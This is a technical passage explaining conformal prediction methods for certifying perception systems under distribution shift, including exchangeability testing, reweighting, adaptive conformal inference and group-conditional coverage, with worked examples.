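A developer can test exchangeability while the system is operating. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews methods for doing this with data that arrive one example at a time. All the methods known at the time used *conformal martingales*. A conformal test martingale is like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against exchangeability.

1. When the true answer for a new example becomes known, compute its nonconformity score and, from the rank of that score, its p-value.
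2. Multiply the capital by 1.5 − p. An unusually large error has a small p-value and increases the capital by up to half.
3. Add the new score to the comparison set.
4. Raise an alarm if the capital reaches a chosen limit, c.

If the data are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so the factor in step 2 averages at most 1 and the gambler cannot expect a profit. Ville's inequality (1939) then limits the probability that the capital *ever* reaches c to 1/c. With c = 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over the system's whole life, however often the developer checks. By contrast, an alarm triggered by every p-value below 1% would go off falsely about once in every hundred examples.

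Step 3 is necessary because the argument for the bound requires independent p-values, and p-values computed against one fixed calibration set depend on each other, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out. Betting on the p-values rather than directly on the data is also necessary because, as *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes, a martingale based on the full data stream stays constant under exchangeability and so can't accumulate evidence.

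Suppose fog makes every new error larger than the median calibration error. The p-values then lie between 0 and 0.5. If the calibration set is large, the capital typically grows by about 24% per example and reaches 100 after about 21 examples.

In normal conditions, the same bet typically loses about 4% per example. After 200 such examples, the capital is down to about one ten-thousandth, and if the fog arrived then, the alarm would take about 63 examples to trigger. Vovk also covers procedures that avoid this delay, such as a version of CUSUM, a classical method that measures the capital's growth from its lowest point. These procedures limit how often false alarms occur, but not the probability of ever having one.

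### Labels, and what silence means

The test needs true labels, which a deployed system rarely has immediately. After an aircraft lands, its recorded satellite-navigation positions can show where the runway was in each frame, and a surveyed map can do the same for railway signals. Dolgov points out that a spacecraft navigating in orbit has no labels at all. A developer can use a proxy, such as disagreement between camera and radar, but it will miss any fault that affects both sensors in the same way.

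Another option is to test only the inputs. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the limits of this approach with a hospital model for sepsis. If a new microbe makes the disease more severe in children, the patients' ages may look the same while the predictions become wrong. Similarly, if vibration tilts a camera slightly, its images may look normal while its distance estimates are biased.

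The standard test can also raise an alarm when nothing dangerous has happened. In another example from Prinster and colleagues, the patients become younger on average, which makes prediction easier but still violates exchangeability. Their method adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm only for changes it cannot correct.

The absence of an alarm does not show that the data are exchangeable, because a test has power mainly against the departures its bets are designed to detect. The bet in the example is designed for unusually large errors and would be poor at detecting misses that cluster together without changing the overall miss rate. *Conformal testing* (2021) constructs bets for sequences of yes/no outcomes in which each outcome depends on the one before, which would suit a record of hits and misses.

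Moderate changes also take a long time to detect. If the miss rate doubles from 5% to 10%, a gambler who bets only on misses, and bets as well as possible, needs about 220 labelled examples on average to reach a capital of 100. These examples have to come from separate approaches, because one foggy approach could produce 500 small p-values in a row and set off an alarm even if fog were no more common than in the calibration data. An aircraft that makes two landings a day would take almost four months to collect 220 approaches, during which its detector would miss twice as often as the certifier had accepted.

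## Methods that keep a guarantee when the data shift

An alarm can show that service data no longer match the calibration data, but it does not restore coverage. Several methods keep some guarantee during a shift, each replacing exchangeability with a different assumption. The developer may have to know how the inputs have changed, bound the size of the change, or supply the true answer soon after every prediction. Such a method helps a certifier only if its assumption is easier to check than exchangeability.

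### Reweighting the calibration images

Suppose a developer calibrates on 900 images taken in clear weather and 100 taken in fog, but the system will spend half its time in fog. If errors are larger in fog, the threshold from this calibration set will be too low. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct the threshold by giving each calibration image a weight:

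w(x) = (density of input x in service) / (density of input x in the calibration data).

If only the share of fog has changed, a clear image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a foggy image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The method then uses a weighted quantile instead of the usual rank.

1. Compute the calibration scores as before, and give each one its image's weight.
2. Add one infinite score, with the weight of the new image.
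3. Divide every weight by the total of all n + 1 weights, so that they sum to 1.
4. Add up the weights from the smallest score upwards. The threshold is the score at which the running total reaches 1 − α.

The infinite score has the same effect as the "+1" in the ordinary formula. If all the weights are equal, the procedure reduces to split conformal prediction.

In a version of the earlier distance-estimator example with fog in place of rain, errors are spread evenly up to 1 m in clear weather and up to 4 m in fog. A tenth of the calibration images are foggy, so the ordinary 90% margin is again about 0.97 m. It covers 97% of the errors in clear weather but only 24% of those in fog, so coverage in service, where half the images are foggy, would be about 61%. After weighting, the clear and foggy calibration images each have a total weight of 500. All the clear errors are below 1 m, so the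 running total of weight reaches 90% at the 81st smallest of the 100 foggy errors, which is about 3.2 m. This margin covers all the clear images and about 80% of the foggy ones, which averages 90% in service.

The proof changes one step of the rank argument. Suppose we know the n + 1 examples but not which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be new. After a shift, the probability that an example is new is proportional to its density in service multiplied by the calibration densities of all the others. Dividing by the product of all n + 1 calibration densities leaves the example's weight, w(x). The new score therefore falls at or below the weighted threshold with probability at least 1 − α. The argument assumes *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and true answers stays the same, so that this relation cancels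 in the division.

Weighting makes the calibration set less informative, because a few foggy images now determine the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360.

The threshold is therefore about as variable as one from 360 unweighted images. Weighting also makes low miss rates harder to reach. A new foggy image has 5/1,005 of the total weight, or about 0.5%, which is assigned to the infinite score. For any α below 0.5%, the prediction set for a foggy image contains every possible answer. Without weights, 1,000 images support a miss rate as low as 0.1%.

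Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables. They resampled the test data to make some inputs more common than in calibration, and repeated the experiment over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary split conformal prediction averaged 82.2% coverage against a target of 90%. Weighting raised this to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Coverage varied more between splits than it did without a shift, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the difference.

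### Whether anyone can know the weights

A developer can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from service inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from service, then p/(1 − p) is proportional to the weight, and the constant cancels when the weights are divided by their total. This method requires images from service but not their true answers, which is a considerable advantage for perception.

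However, five input variables are much easier to handle than a camera image with hundreds of thousands of pixels. Tibshirani and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio of two high-dimensional densities is difficult to estimate. A new camera might leave a faint pattern in every image, which would let the classifier recognise service images with near certainty. The new image would then have almost all the weight, and its prediction set would contain every answer. A mild form of this problem occurred even with the wing sections, where one type of classifier sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1. That implies an infinite weight, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

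The problem is much easier if the shift acts through one simple variable. If only the weather has changed, and foggy images in service resemble foggy images in calibration, the ratio of image densities equals the ratio of weather frequencies. The developer then needs to estimate how often each kind of weather occurs in calibration and in service, instead of modeling all possible images.

A certifier could check those frequencies against weather records and the operator's timetable. A moderate error may not be serious. If the true share of fog is 60% instead of 50%, the 3.2 m margin still covers 88% of cases. The developer could also calibrate for the highest share of fog the operator expects. If that share is 60%, the margin would be about 3.3 m.

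The other half of the premise is harder to check. Fog in service might be denser than fog in the calibration images, and the developer would need labelled images from service to tell whether the errors had grown. Weighting also can't help if the calibration set is missing a condition such as snow, because there are no images of it to give more weight to.

A similar correction exists for *label shift*. Here the frequencies of the true answers change, as on a line with more red signals, but the images for each answer still look the same. The weight depends on the true answer, which is unknown for the new image, so the method tests each candidate label with the weight that label would have. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that weights can in principle correct for any change that introduces no new kind of example, including a joint change in images and answers. But they consider the general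 method useful only where someone can estimate the weights, and name covariate shift and label shift as the main cases.

### What validity for any distribution requires

A 2024 theorem by Prinster and colleagues uses the same idea to extend coverage to any data distribution. They weight each example by the summed probability density of all orderings of the data that put it last, divided by the sum for all orderings. The developer therefore needs the joint density of the calibration data and the new example, including all dependence among them.

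The computation is also prohibitive in general. With n calibration examples there are (n+1)! orderings, or about 3.6 million for nine examples and more than 10¹⁵⁷ for 99. Exchangeability removes both difficulties because it makes every ordering equally probable, so the density cancels.

Prinster and colleagues made the method practical where a program chooses its next data point at random, using probabilities it computes. The density of the true answer given the input cancels, leaving only densities already available to the program. They also reduced computation by accounting for only the last few choices. In a simulated search for fluorescent proteins, which started with 32 training and 32 calibration examples, versions that used the last three or four choices kept their target coverage for all ten steps, although some of their intervals were infinitely wide. Standard split conformal prediction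 did not keep its target coverage throughout.

A certifier could check this premise for an inspection drone that picks its next viewpoint at random and records the probabilities, as long as nothing else about the data changes. For a camera on a train, nobody can write down the joint density of the images, so the theorem provides no usable evidence.

### A limit on the coverage lost to an unknown shift

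Even if nobody can describe the shift, a developer might still be able to argue that it is small. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds the loss of coverage in terms of *total-variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome.

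Their method also gives each calibration example a weight wᵢ, but the developer fixes these weights in advance, between 0 and 1, without looking at the data. Let dᵢ measure how much the distribution of the whole sequence of scores changes when the new example trades places with calibration example i. Then

miss rate ≤ α + (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero, so the guarantee holds in full whatever weights the developer chose. Weighted conformal prediction, by contrast, can lose coverage if the developer corrects for a shift that never happened. Setting every wᵢ to 1 gives the ordinary method, so the bound also limits how much coverage ordinary conformal prediction can lose.

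Giving older data less weight helps conformal prediction stay near its target coverage when conditions drift. Barber and colleagues tested this on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a target coverage of 90% and weights that fell by 1% with each step into the past. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the values, and the weighted version covered 89.0%. When they shuffled the records to make them exchangeable, the figures were 89.9% and 90.8%. In a simulation with gradual drift, weighting raised coverage from 83.8% to 88.8%.

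These are useful gains at a miss rate of 10%. At the miss rates that safety requires, the bound becomes very demanding because the loss is added to α. Take α = 10⁻⁴ and a distance of 0.001 for every calibration example. The miss rate could then be as high as

0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011,

which is eleven times the target. With α = 0.1, the same distance would raise the limit only from 10% to 10.1%.

A realistic failure can come very close to this limit. Suppose one service image in 1,000 shows heavy snow, which never occurs in the calibration data, and the other 999 are distributed like the calibration images. The distance between the service and calibration distributions is then only 0.001. If the prediction set is wrong on every snow image, those images alone cause a miss rate of 0.001, and the others add nearly 0.0001.

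The bound can be looser still if the developer knows only the distances between individual examples. For independent data, Barber and colleagues show that exchanging two examples can double the distance, so the bound would allow a miss rate of about 21 times the target. The factor of two is unnecessary if all the calibration examples come from one distribution, because changing the distribution of the new example alone can raise the probability of a miss by at most the distance itself.

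Discounting old data also conflicts with low miss rates. If weights fall by 1% per step, the calibration weights add up to at most 99, so the infinite score has at least 1% of the total weight. The method then can't support a miss rate below 1%, however much data the developer collects. For α = 10⁻⁴, the weights could fall by at most 0.01% per step. If the distribution's distance from the present one grows by ε with each step into the past, Barber and colleagues bound the lost coverage by 2ε/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the factor that multiplies the weights at each step. With ρ = 0.9999, this bound is at most 10⁻⁴ only if ε is at most 5 × 10⁻⁹.

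Distances this small would be very hard for a certifier to check. An operator would have to inspect about 3,000 independent service images, and find no example, to rule out with 95% confidence one named condition that affects one image in 1,000. Keeping the added misses to a tenth of the target would require about 300,000 images. Even then, the inspection would cover only the named condition, while total-variation distance covers every possible difference. Measuring the distance between scores instead of images is easier, since a score is a single number, but it requires labelled service data. With enough labelled data to do this well, the operator could measure the miss rate directly.

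Barber and colleagues say that developers need only a qualitative idea of the likely drift to choose sensible weights. This is reasonable advice for improving coverage, but a safety claim needs a quantitative estimate. Hullman's doubt about whether developers know in advance how reliable their prediction sets will be also applies here.

### Inputs that change by a limited amount

A developer can instead assume that changes to an image, for example from sensor noise or compression, alter no pixel by more than a small, stated amount. Suppose the developer can also prove that such a change never moves the nonconformity score by more than b. If the true answer scored at most q on the clean image, it scores at most q + b on the altered one. Raising the threshold from q to q + b therefore preserves the original coverage, even if an attacker chooses the worst permitted change for every image.

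In the distance example, the margin was 2.0 m. If small pixel changes can move the network's estimate by at most 0.3 m, a margin of 2.3 m keeps the 80% guarantee. The clean images must still be exchangeable with the calibration images.

Part of this premise suits certification well, because an independent body can verify a mathematical proof about a fixed network. But a small enough b is hard to get. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues noted that bounds on how much a large network's output can change are often too loose for industrial use. A loose bound makes the margin very wide. The limit on the pixels also excludes many of the changes that concern a certifier most. Fog or a slight tilt of the camera can alter nearly every pixel by a large amount.

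In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) describe a related approach by Maxime Cauchois and colleagues, which limits the change in the whole distribution instead of the change in each image. The developer states how far the service distribution may be from the calibration distribution, then uses a single, more cautious value of α that is valid for every distribution within that limit. The developer cannot determine the limit from the calibration data, so a certifier would again have to judge an assumption about future conditions.

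### Correcting the miss rate as answers arrive

The method that Gibbs and Candès propose, *adaptive conformal inference*, makes no assumption about how the data change. It uses feedback. After each prediction, the software learns the true answer and adjusts the miss rate that it uses for the next one:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target, αₜ is the working value at step t, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The step size γ determines how quickly the method reacts. A miss lowers αₜ, which makes the next set larger, and a success raises αₜ slightly. If αₜ falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, and if it rises above 1, the set is empty.

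With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.00475 and a success raises it by 0.00025. Nineteen successes cancel one miss, so αₜ stays level only if the system misses exactly 5% of the time.

The proof needs two facts. The first is that αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. This holds because no step is larger than γ, and αₜ moves back toward the range from 0 to 1 whenever it leaves it. When αₜ is below 0, the set contains every possible outcome, so the next prediction cannot miss and αₜ rises. When αₜ is above 1, the set is empty, so the next prediction must miss and αₜ falls.

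The other fact is that the updates add up. Summing the rule over T predictions cancels all the intermediate values and leaves

αₜ₊₁ at the end − α₁ = γT × (α − average miss rate).

Rearranging gives

average miss rate − α = (α₁ − final value) / (γT).

Since the final value lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the average miss rate differs from the target by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT). If α₁ is also 0.05 and T = 10,000, this is

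(0.95 + 0.005) / (0.005 × 10,000) = 0.0191,

or 1.9 percentage points. Most of that range is on the safe side. The average miss rate exceeds the target only if the final value is below α₁, and the final value cannot be below −0.005. The excess is therefore at most 0.055/50, or 0.11 points. Over 10,000 predictions, the average miss rate must lie between about 3.1% and 5.1%, even if an adversary chooses the data.

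Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of stock prices, aiming for 90% coverage. They show four stocks, chosen from twelve because a fixed α clearly failed on them. On one, the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed method lost coverage during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year periods stayed within the range that independent misses at the target rate would produce. It also stayed near 90% on county results from the 2020 US presidential election, where the fixed method lost coverage each time the results moved to a new time zone. Even with adaptation, coverage varied much more widely when the researchers used a score that did not divide the stock errors by their expected size.

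### Why the average says little about a perception system

Coverage here is an average over the whole stream of predictions, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as a weaker guarantee than the usual one. It does not guarantee anything about any particular prediction, and for a vehicle the timing of the misses can matter more than their number.

The update rule can make misses cluster. Suppose a train's detector succeeds 1,000 times in a row in clear weather. The working value αₜ rises from 0.05 to 0.30, and the margins shrink. If the train then enters dense fog, the system can miss 64 times in a row, about two seconds at 30 frames per second, before αₜ falls below 0 and the set expands to include everything. Starting from 0.05, the longest possible run would have been 11. A larger γ would shorten these runs but make the margins less stable, and Gibbs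 and Candès give no rule for choosing γ without knowing how fast conditions change.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the sets are useful. The earlier estimator that ignores the camera would satisfy it by returning the set of all possible distances 19 times, then the empty set once, and repeating that cycle.

At low miss rates, the method can behave almost this badly with a real detector. With α = 10⁻⁴ and γ still at 0.005, a single miss lowers αₜ from 0.0001 to about −0.0049, and each success then raises it by only 0.0000005. The system would return every possible answer for about the next 9,800 predictions. Reducing γ to 10⁻⁵ avoids this, but the bound then allows up to 11 misses more than the one expected in 10,000 predictions. It takes about 1.1 million predictions before the bound ensures that the average miss rate is at most 10% above the target.

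The greatest obstacle is probably the need for a true answer after every prediction. A certifier can verify the update rule by reading the code, and the theorem requires no assumption about the weather, but something has to supply a correct value of errₜ each time. If another sensor does this and overlooks half of the misses, the method will keep the *recorded* miss rate near 5% while the true rate is near 10%. If the vehicle carries a sensor good enough to check every prediction, it might do better to use that sensor directly.

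Adaptation also changes the product after approval. The certifier assessed a threshold for one value of α, but the system in service uses a series of values that nobody has tested together. One remedy is to cap αₜ at its certified starting value. If the calibration set stays fixed, no margin would then be smaller than the certified one. The cap can only lower αₜ, so by the same sum as in the derivation above, the average miss rate still exceeds the target by at most 0.11 points. In the fog example, the longest run of misses would be 11 instead of 64. The cap would make the sets larger in easy conditions, and the rest of the system would still need a safe response when the set contains every answer.

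### True answers that arrive late

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026), one of two 2026 papers on delayed answers, studies predictions whose true answers arrive τ steps later. Each update starts from the working value that the system used for the prediction whose answer has just arrived. With a delay of five steps, prediction 6 depends on the result of prediction 1, prediction 7 on the result of prediction 2, and so on. The stream therefore splits into five, each of which follows the ordinary rule.

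The earlier derivation therefore applies to each stream, but each has only T/τ predictions, so the bound is τ times as large. With the same settings as before and a delay of ten steps, the limit of 1.9 points becomes about 19, and the limit on excess misses grows from 0.11 to 1.1 points.

*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) keeps one working value for all predictions and applies each correction when the answer arrives, up to D rounds late. The danger is that several misses may already be on their way when αₜ falls below 0, so it can fall further than before. In the paper's guarantee, the two terms that limit this overshoot grow by a factor of D, while the rest of the bound does not. Applying the same reasoning to the earlier example gives these limits on the average miss rate over 10,000 predictions, in percentage points above the 5% target:

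| Delay (predictions) | Separate working values | One shared working value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 33 | 3.0 |

A delay of 300 frames is ten seconds at 30 frames per second. With that delay, separate values give a bound that is useless over 10,000 frames, while a shared value still limits the average miss rate to about 8%. These are worst-case bounds, and typical performance may be much better. In the paper on panel data, the delayed version is only theoretical, and the experiments use the ordinary one-round delay.

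A bound on the average also doesn't show whether a late correction is still relevant. El Halabi and Brandt suggest comparing the delay with the time over which past errors remain informative. A ten-second delay may matter little in fog that lasts an hour, but a correction for one second of glare would arrive after the glare had gone. In their simulations, this ratio predicted performance well when each error resembled the previous one and the resemblance faded steadily. It predicted performance less well when the process switched between distinct states, which may be closer to a train entering and leaving tunnels.

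If an aircraft learns the runway's true position only after landing, the method cannot adapt during the approach. It could still adapt between approaches, using one result from each. At two landings a day, collecting 10,000 results would take almost 14 years. After the first year, with about 730 results, the bound would still allow an average miss rate of 6.5%.

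## Why coverage cannot be guaranteed for every individual case

Even when service data match the calibration data perfectly, a 95% average can hide a condition in which every prediction set fails. Suppose 2% of a train's camera images show fog at night, and the prediction set misses the signal in all of them. If coverage on the other images is 96.9%, overall coverage is

0.98 × 96.9% + 0.02 × 0% ≈ 95%.

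The developer has calibrated correctly, and a held-out test of overall coverage would confirm the result.

A safety assessor asks about the 2% of misses because they occur together. On a foggy night, the train would pass many signals in a row without a usable prediction set, just when the driver most needed help. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Vovk remarks that if a method errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, both groups could object to calling its error rate 5%.

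The obvious remedy is to require *conditional coverage* at every input x:

P(the prediction set contains the true answer, given that the input is x) ≥ 1 − α.

### The impossibility result

Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* that, for continuous inputs, no useful method can guarantee coverage of at least 1 − α at every input without assumptions about the data's distribution. Vovk proved a version that also covers classification. If the answer is a number, a method with this guarantee must produce a prediction set of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input. If the answer is a label, the set must include each possible label with at least that probability. For the 43 types of traffic sign in the German collection and α = 0.05, the sets would contain at least 40.85 labels on average, however good the classifier.

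Coverage cannot be guaranteed for every individual case because a finite sample cannot rule out different behaviour near an input it does not contain. The five-step argument below uses a distance estimator with α = 0.05 as an example.

1. Suppose that for some image x, the method returns a short interval, such as 38 to 42 m, for more than 5% of the calibration sets that the developer might draw.
2. Take a group of images almost identical to x, so small that it makes up one in ten million of all images. A calibration set of 1,000 images has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of including any of them.
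3. Imagine a second world that differs from the real one only within this group, where the true distances are spread evenly over an enormous range.
4. Calibration sets from the two worlds are almost always indistinguishable, so the method returns the short interval about equally often in both.
5. In the second world, the short interval almost always misses. The method must have 95% coverage at every input in every possible world, so it cannot return short intervals more than 5% of the time.

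Nothing can remove the 5% exception. The earlier estimator, which ignores the camera and returns an empty set 5% of the time, has exactly 95% coverage at every input, so it meets the requirement even though it is useless.

The argument also applies to digital images, which are not strictly continuous because a camera can produce only a finite number of them. It requires only that the image be very unlikely to appear in the calibration set. If an image has a probability of one in a billion and there are 1,000 calibration examples, the lower limit on the probability of including each label falls by at most one in a million. The argument does not apply to an input that recurs often, because the developer can calibrate on its repeats alone.

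Nearly identical scenes usually produce similar errors, and an engineer who is willing to assume this can get closer to coverage for each individual case. Lei and Wasserman describe a method that approaches this conditional coverage as the sample grows, provided the distribution is smooth enough. However, a tiny change to an image can sharply change a neural network's output, and with it the error. The calibration data cannot establish that the smoothness assumption holds, so a certifier would need other grounds for accepting it.

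### Coverage for every group above a minimum size

Barber and colleagues studied a weaker requirement that ignores very rare groups. Coverage must be at least 1 − α on *every* group of inputs whose probability is at least δ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, the prediction sets must contain the correct answer at least 95% of the time in every condition that makes up at least 2% of the images, including night fog.

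Ordinary conformal prediction can meet this requirement if the developer sets a much lower miss rate, αδ. Misses within a group cannot outnumber misses overall, so

miss rate in the group ≤ overall miss rate / share of images in the group ≤ αδ/δ = α.

In the fog example, αδ is 0.001, so the developer needs overall coverage of 99.9%. The same division shows what an overall guarantee permits in the worst case:

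| Overall miss rate | Fewest calibration examples | Highest possible miss rate in a 2% group | Highest possible miss rate in a 0.1% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 5% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 0.5% | 10% |

A stricter coverage target makes the prediction sets larger. If errors are normally distributed, raising coverage from 95% to 99.9% increases the margin from 1.96 to 3.29 standard deviations, or by about two thirds. Perception errors often include a few very large ones, which could make the increase much greater.

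Barber and colleagues prove that a cleverer method can do little better. Let L be the shortest average length that intervals with overall coverage of 1 − αδ could have if their designer knew the true distribution. Their theorem implies that, when inputs are continuous, any method that meets the weaker requirement for all distributions produces prediction sets with an average length of at least (1 − α)L. With α = 0.05, the average can be at most 5% shorter than L. Even that reduction would require returning an empty set at random for some inputs, which safety engineers would not want.

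The requirement is so hard to meet because it applies to every possible group, including groups that nobody could describe. Suppose a method misses on 0.2% of images. A group made up of those images and enough others to reach 2% of the total would have a miss rate of 10%. This assumes that the image alone determines whether the prediction set misses, which a finite sample cannot disprove when no image recurs.

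One might instead require coverage only for groups of similar images, but the result depends on how the developer measures similarity. Barber and colleagues show that the same lower limit on length applies if the family of groups is too varied for the amount of data. For groups defined by distance in a space of d dimensions, and a guarantee that must hold for all exchangeable data, the limit applies when d + 1 is at least 2n + 2. A grey image of 600 by 600 pixels has 360,000 dimensions, so comparing raw pixels would not work with fewer than about 180,000 labelled examples. Groups defined by a few measured quantities, such as visibility and time of day, are much more manageable.

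### Separate calibration for named groups

The simplest way to obtain coverage for particular conditions is to define them in advance and calibrate separately for each. The developer sorts the calibration examples into non-overlapping groups and computes a threshold for each group. In service, the system identifies the new input's group and uses that group's threshold. The usual rank argument then applies within each group, so each has coverage of at least 1 − α. Geng and colleagues took a similar approach when they computed bounds for different regions of a vehicle's state space.

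Separate calibration also keeps the guarantee valid when the mix of conditions within an operational design domain changes. If coverage is at least 95% by day and at least 95% at night, it is at least 95% for any mixture of the two. An operator could therefore run more night services without invalidating the guarantee, provided the distribution of images within each group stayed the same.

A guarantee for each group requires data from each group. If 2% of images show night fog, random collection takes about 950 images to reach the minimum of 19 foggy examples for a 5% miss rate, and about 50,000 to reach the 999 needed for 0.1%. Filming deliberately in night fog takes far fewer images and keeps the guarantee valid, because exchangeability only has to hold within the group. But 999 frames from one foggy night would still amount to little more than one independent example.

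Vovk advises against groups of fewer than about 100 examples, because coverage varies widely from one small calibration set to another. Combining conditions multiplies the number of groups. Five kinds of weather, three light levels and four types of track make 60 combinations, which require 6,000 examples at 100 per group, or about 60,000 at 999 per group.

The groups can also be defined by the true label. Vovk tested this on 4,601 emails, using 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing, and averaged the results over eight random splits. With an intended miss rate of 5%, ordinary split conformal prediction omitted the true label from its prediction set for 3.64% of legitimate emails and 9.06% of spam. Using a separate threshold for each label changed these rates to 5.10% and 5.15%. It also raised the share of sets containing both labels, but only from 0.41% to 1.15%.

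A system that sets a separate threshold for each label does not need the true label during operation, because it compares each candidate label's score with the threshold for that label. The developer can also choose a different miss rate for each label, such as a lower one for red signals than for green. Fog is not one of the candidate labels, so a system with a separate threshold for fog needs some way to detect it.

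### Groups that overlap

An image can belong to several groups at once, such as "night", "fog" and "tunnel entrance". Using the largest threshold of all the groups that contain it would be safe but often too cautious. In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) instead add up a contribution from each group, with all the contributions fitted jointly. A basic threshold of 0.8 m might increase by 0.3 m at night and 1.5 m in fog, giving 2.6 m for a foggy night.

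They fit the contributions by *quantile regression*, which penalises margins that are too small more heavily than margins that are too large. With α = 0.05, the penalty is 0.95 for each metre by which the margin falls short of the error and 0.05 for each metre by which it exceeds the error. Slightly raising the contribution for fog lowers the penalty by 0.95 per metre on every foggy image whose error exceeds its margin and raises it by 0.05 per metre on every other foggy image. These effects balance when the error exceeds the margin on 5% of foggy images. The same is true for each of the other groups.

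To extend this result to a new image, the method includes the image in the fit with a trial value for its unknown score, as full conformal prediction does. The new image is then exchangeable with the calibration images, and its coverage in every named group is at least 1 − α. For continuous scores, coverage in a group also cannot exceed

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × share of images in the group).

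If there are ten groups and one makes up 2% of images, 99,999 calibration examples guarantee that coverage in that group is between 95% and 95.5%. With 9,999 examples, the upper bound rises to 100%, which is no constraint. The lower bound is still 95%, so too little data may make the prediction sets unnecessarily large but does not reduce the guaranteed coverage.

The guarantee applies only to the groups the developer lists. If the list contains "night" and "fog" but not their combination, coverage could be 95% in each group even if the prediction sets miss the correct answer on most foggy nights. To extend the guarantee to foggy nights, the developer must add them as a separate group.

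The same method can guarantee coverage for a family of distribution shifts. For the groups above, this family includes any service distribution obtainable by reweighting the named groups, so the developer doesn't need to know what share of future cases will involve fog. This improves on the weighting method of Tibshirani and colleagues, which corrects for one known shift. But *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that the developer must know precisely which types of shift to expect, and that the prediction sets may become too large to be useful.

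Gibbs and colleagues tested the method by predicting violent crime rates in communities, with 650 calibration examples and a target coverage of 90%. They reweighted the test data towards communities with a higher share of each of four racial groups. Their method reached the target under every weighting, while ordinary split conformal prediction reached it only on average. They also used a more flexible version to estimate coverage for kinds of community without an exact guarantee, and found that coverage would be too low in places with older populations. A certifier would find such a warning useful, but someone still has to decide which kinds of community, or weather, to examine.

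A further extension, *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025), allows groups that depend on both the input and the true answer, such as red signals at night. The limit on its coverage error is looser when there are more groups, and looser for rarer groups.

### Scores that adapt to difficulty

Many developers try to avoid defining groups by using a score that gives wider intervals to harder images, such as the error divided by its predicted size. In practice, these scores often make coverage more even.

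Adaptive scores do not guarantee coverage in any particular group. Cherian points out that even conformalized quantile regression adjusts every interval by the same amount in its conformal step. If the model underestimates the uncertainty in night fog, it will predict narrow limits there, and an adjustment based on all images may do little to widen them. Gibbs and colleagues note that methods of this kind have at most weak guarantees, which hold only as the sample becomes very large. An adaptive score is still a good starting point for separate calibration, because it leaves less for the group thresholds to correct.

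### Coverage for one calibration set

All these group guarantees average over the calibration sets that a developer might have drawn. For the set actually drawn, Duchi's 2025 result on ordinary split conformal prediction gives a tighter bound than Vovk's simple formula, particularly at low miss rates. With 9,999 independent examples, a target miss rate of 0.1% and 95% confidence, Vovk's formula bounds the true miss rate at 1.2 percentage points above the target, while Duchi's result bounds it at 0.13 points above. The exact binomial calculation gives an even tighter bound, but Duchi's argument also extends to thresholds that vary with the input.

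For d named groups, he fits the contributions once on the calibration data, without refitting for each new image. He proves that, with high probability, the miss rate in every group is at most

α + c × [√(αd log n / (np)) + d log n / (np)],

where p is the group's share of images, c is an unspecified constant, and a small term for the chosen confidence is left out. The product np is roughly the number of calibration images from that group, so rare groups have the weakest guarantee. Duchi also shows that this rate of improvement is close to the best possible for methods that fit a threshold in this way, when error in either direction counts.

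The formula is more useful for planning than for certification. If c were 1, then with 10,000 images, ten groups and a 5% target, the miss rate in a group making up 2% of the images could be as high as 66%. With a million images, the limit would be about 7.5%. Calibrating each group separately gives a much lower limit if the groups do not overlap. The 200 or so foggy images among the 10,000 can show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate in fog is below about 8%.

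Fitting the threshold only once also tends to leave coverage slightly too low. Ordinary split conformal prediction corrects this with its "+1", but Duchi describes the equivalent correction for varying thresholds as an open problem. The shortfall is larger when there are many groups relative to the amount of data. Gibbs and colleagues found noticeable undercoverage in simulations with one group for every 10 or 20 calibration examples.

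Duchi ran an exploratory experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. He fitted a classifier on 50,000 images and calibrated it on 10,000, with a target of 90% coverage. To create subgroups, he chose ten random directions in the space of features that a neural network computes from the images, and took the 20% of test images at either end of each direction. He repeated the experiment ten times.

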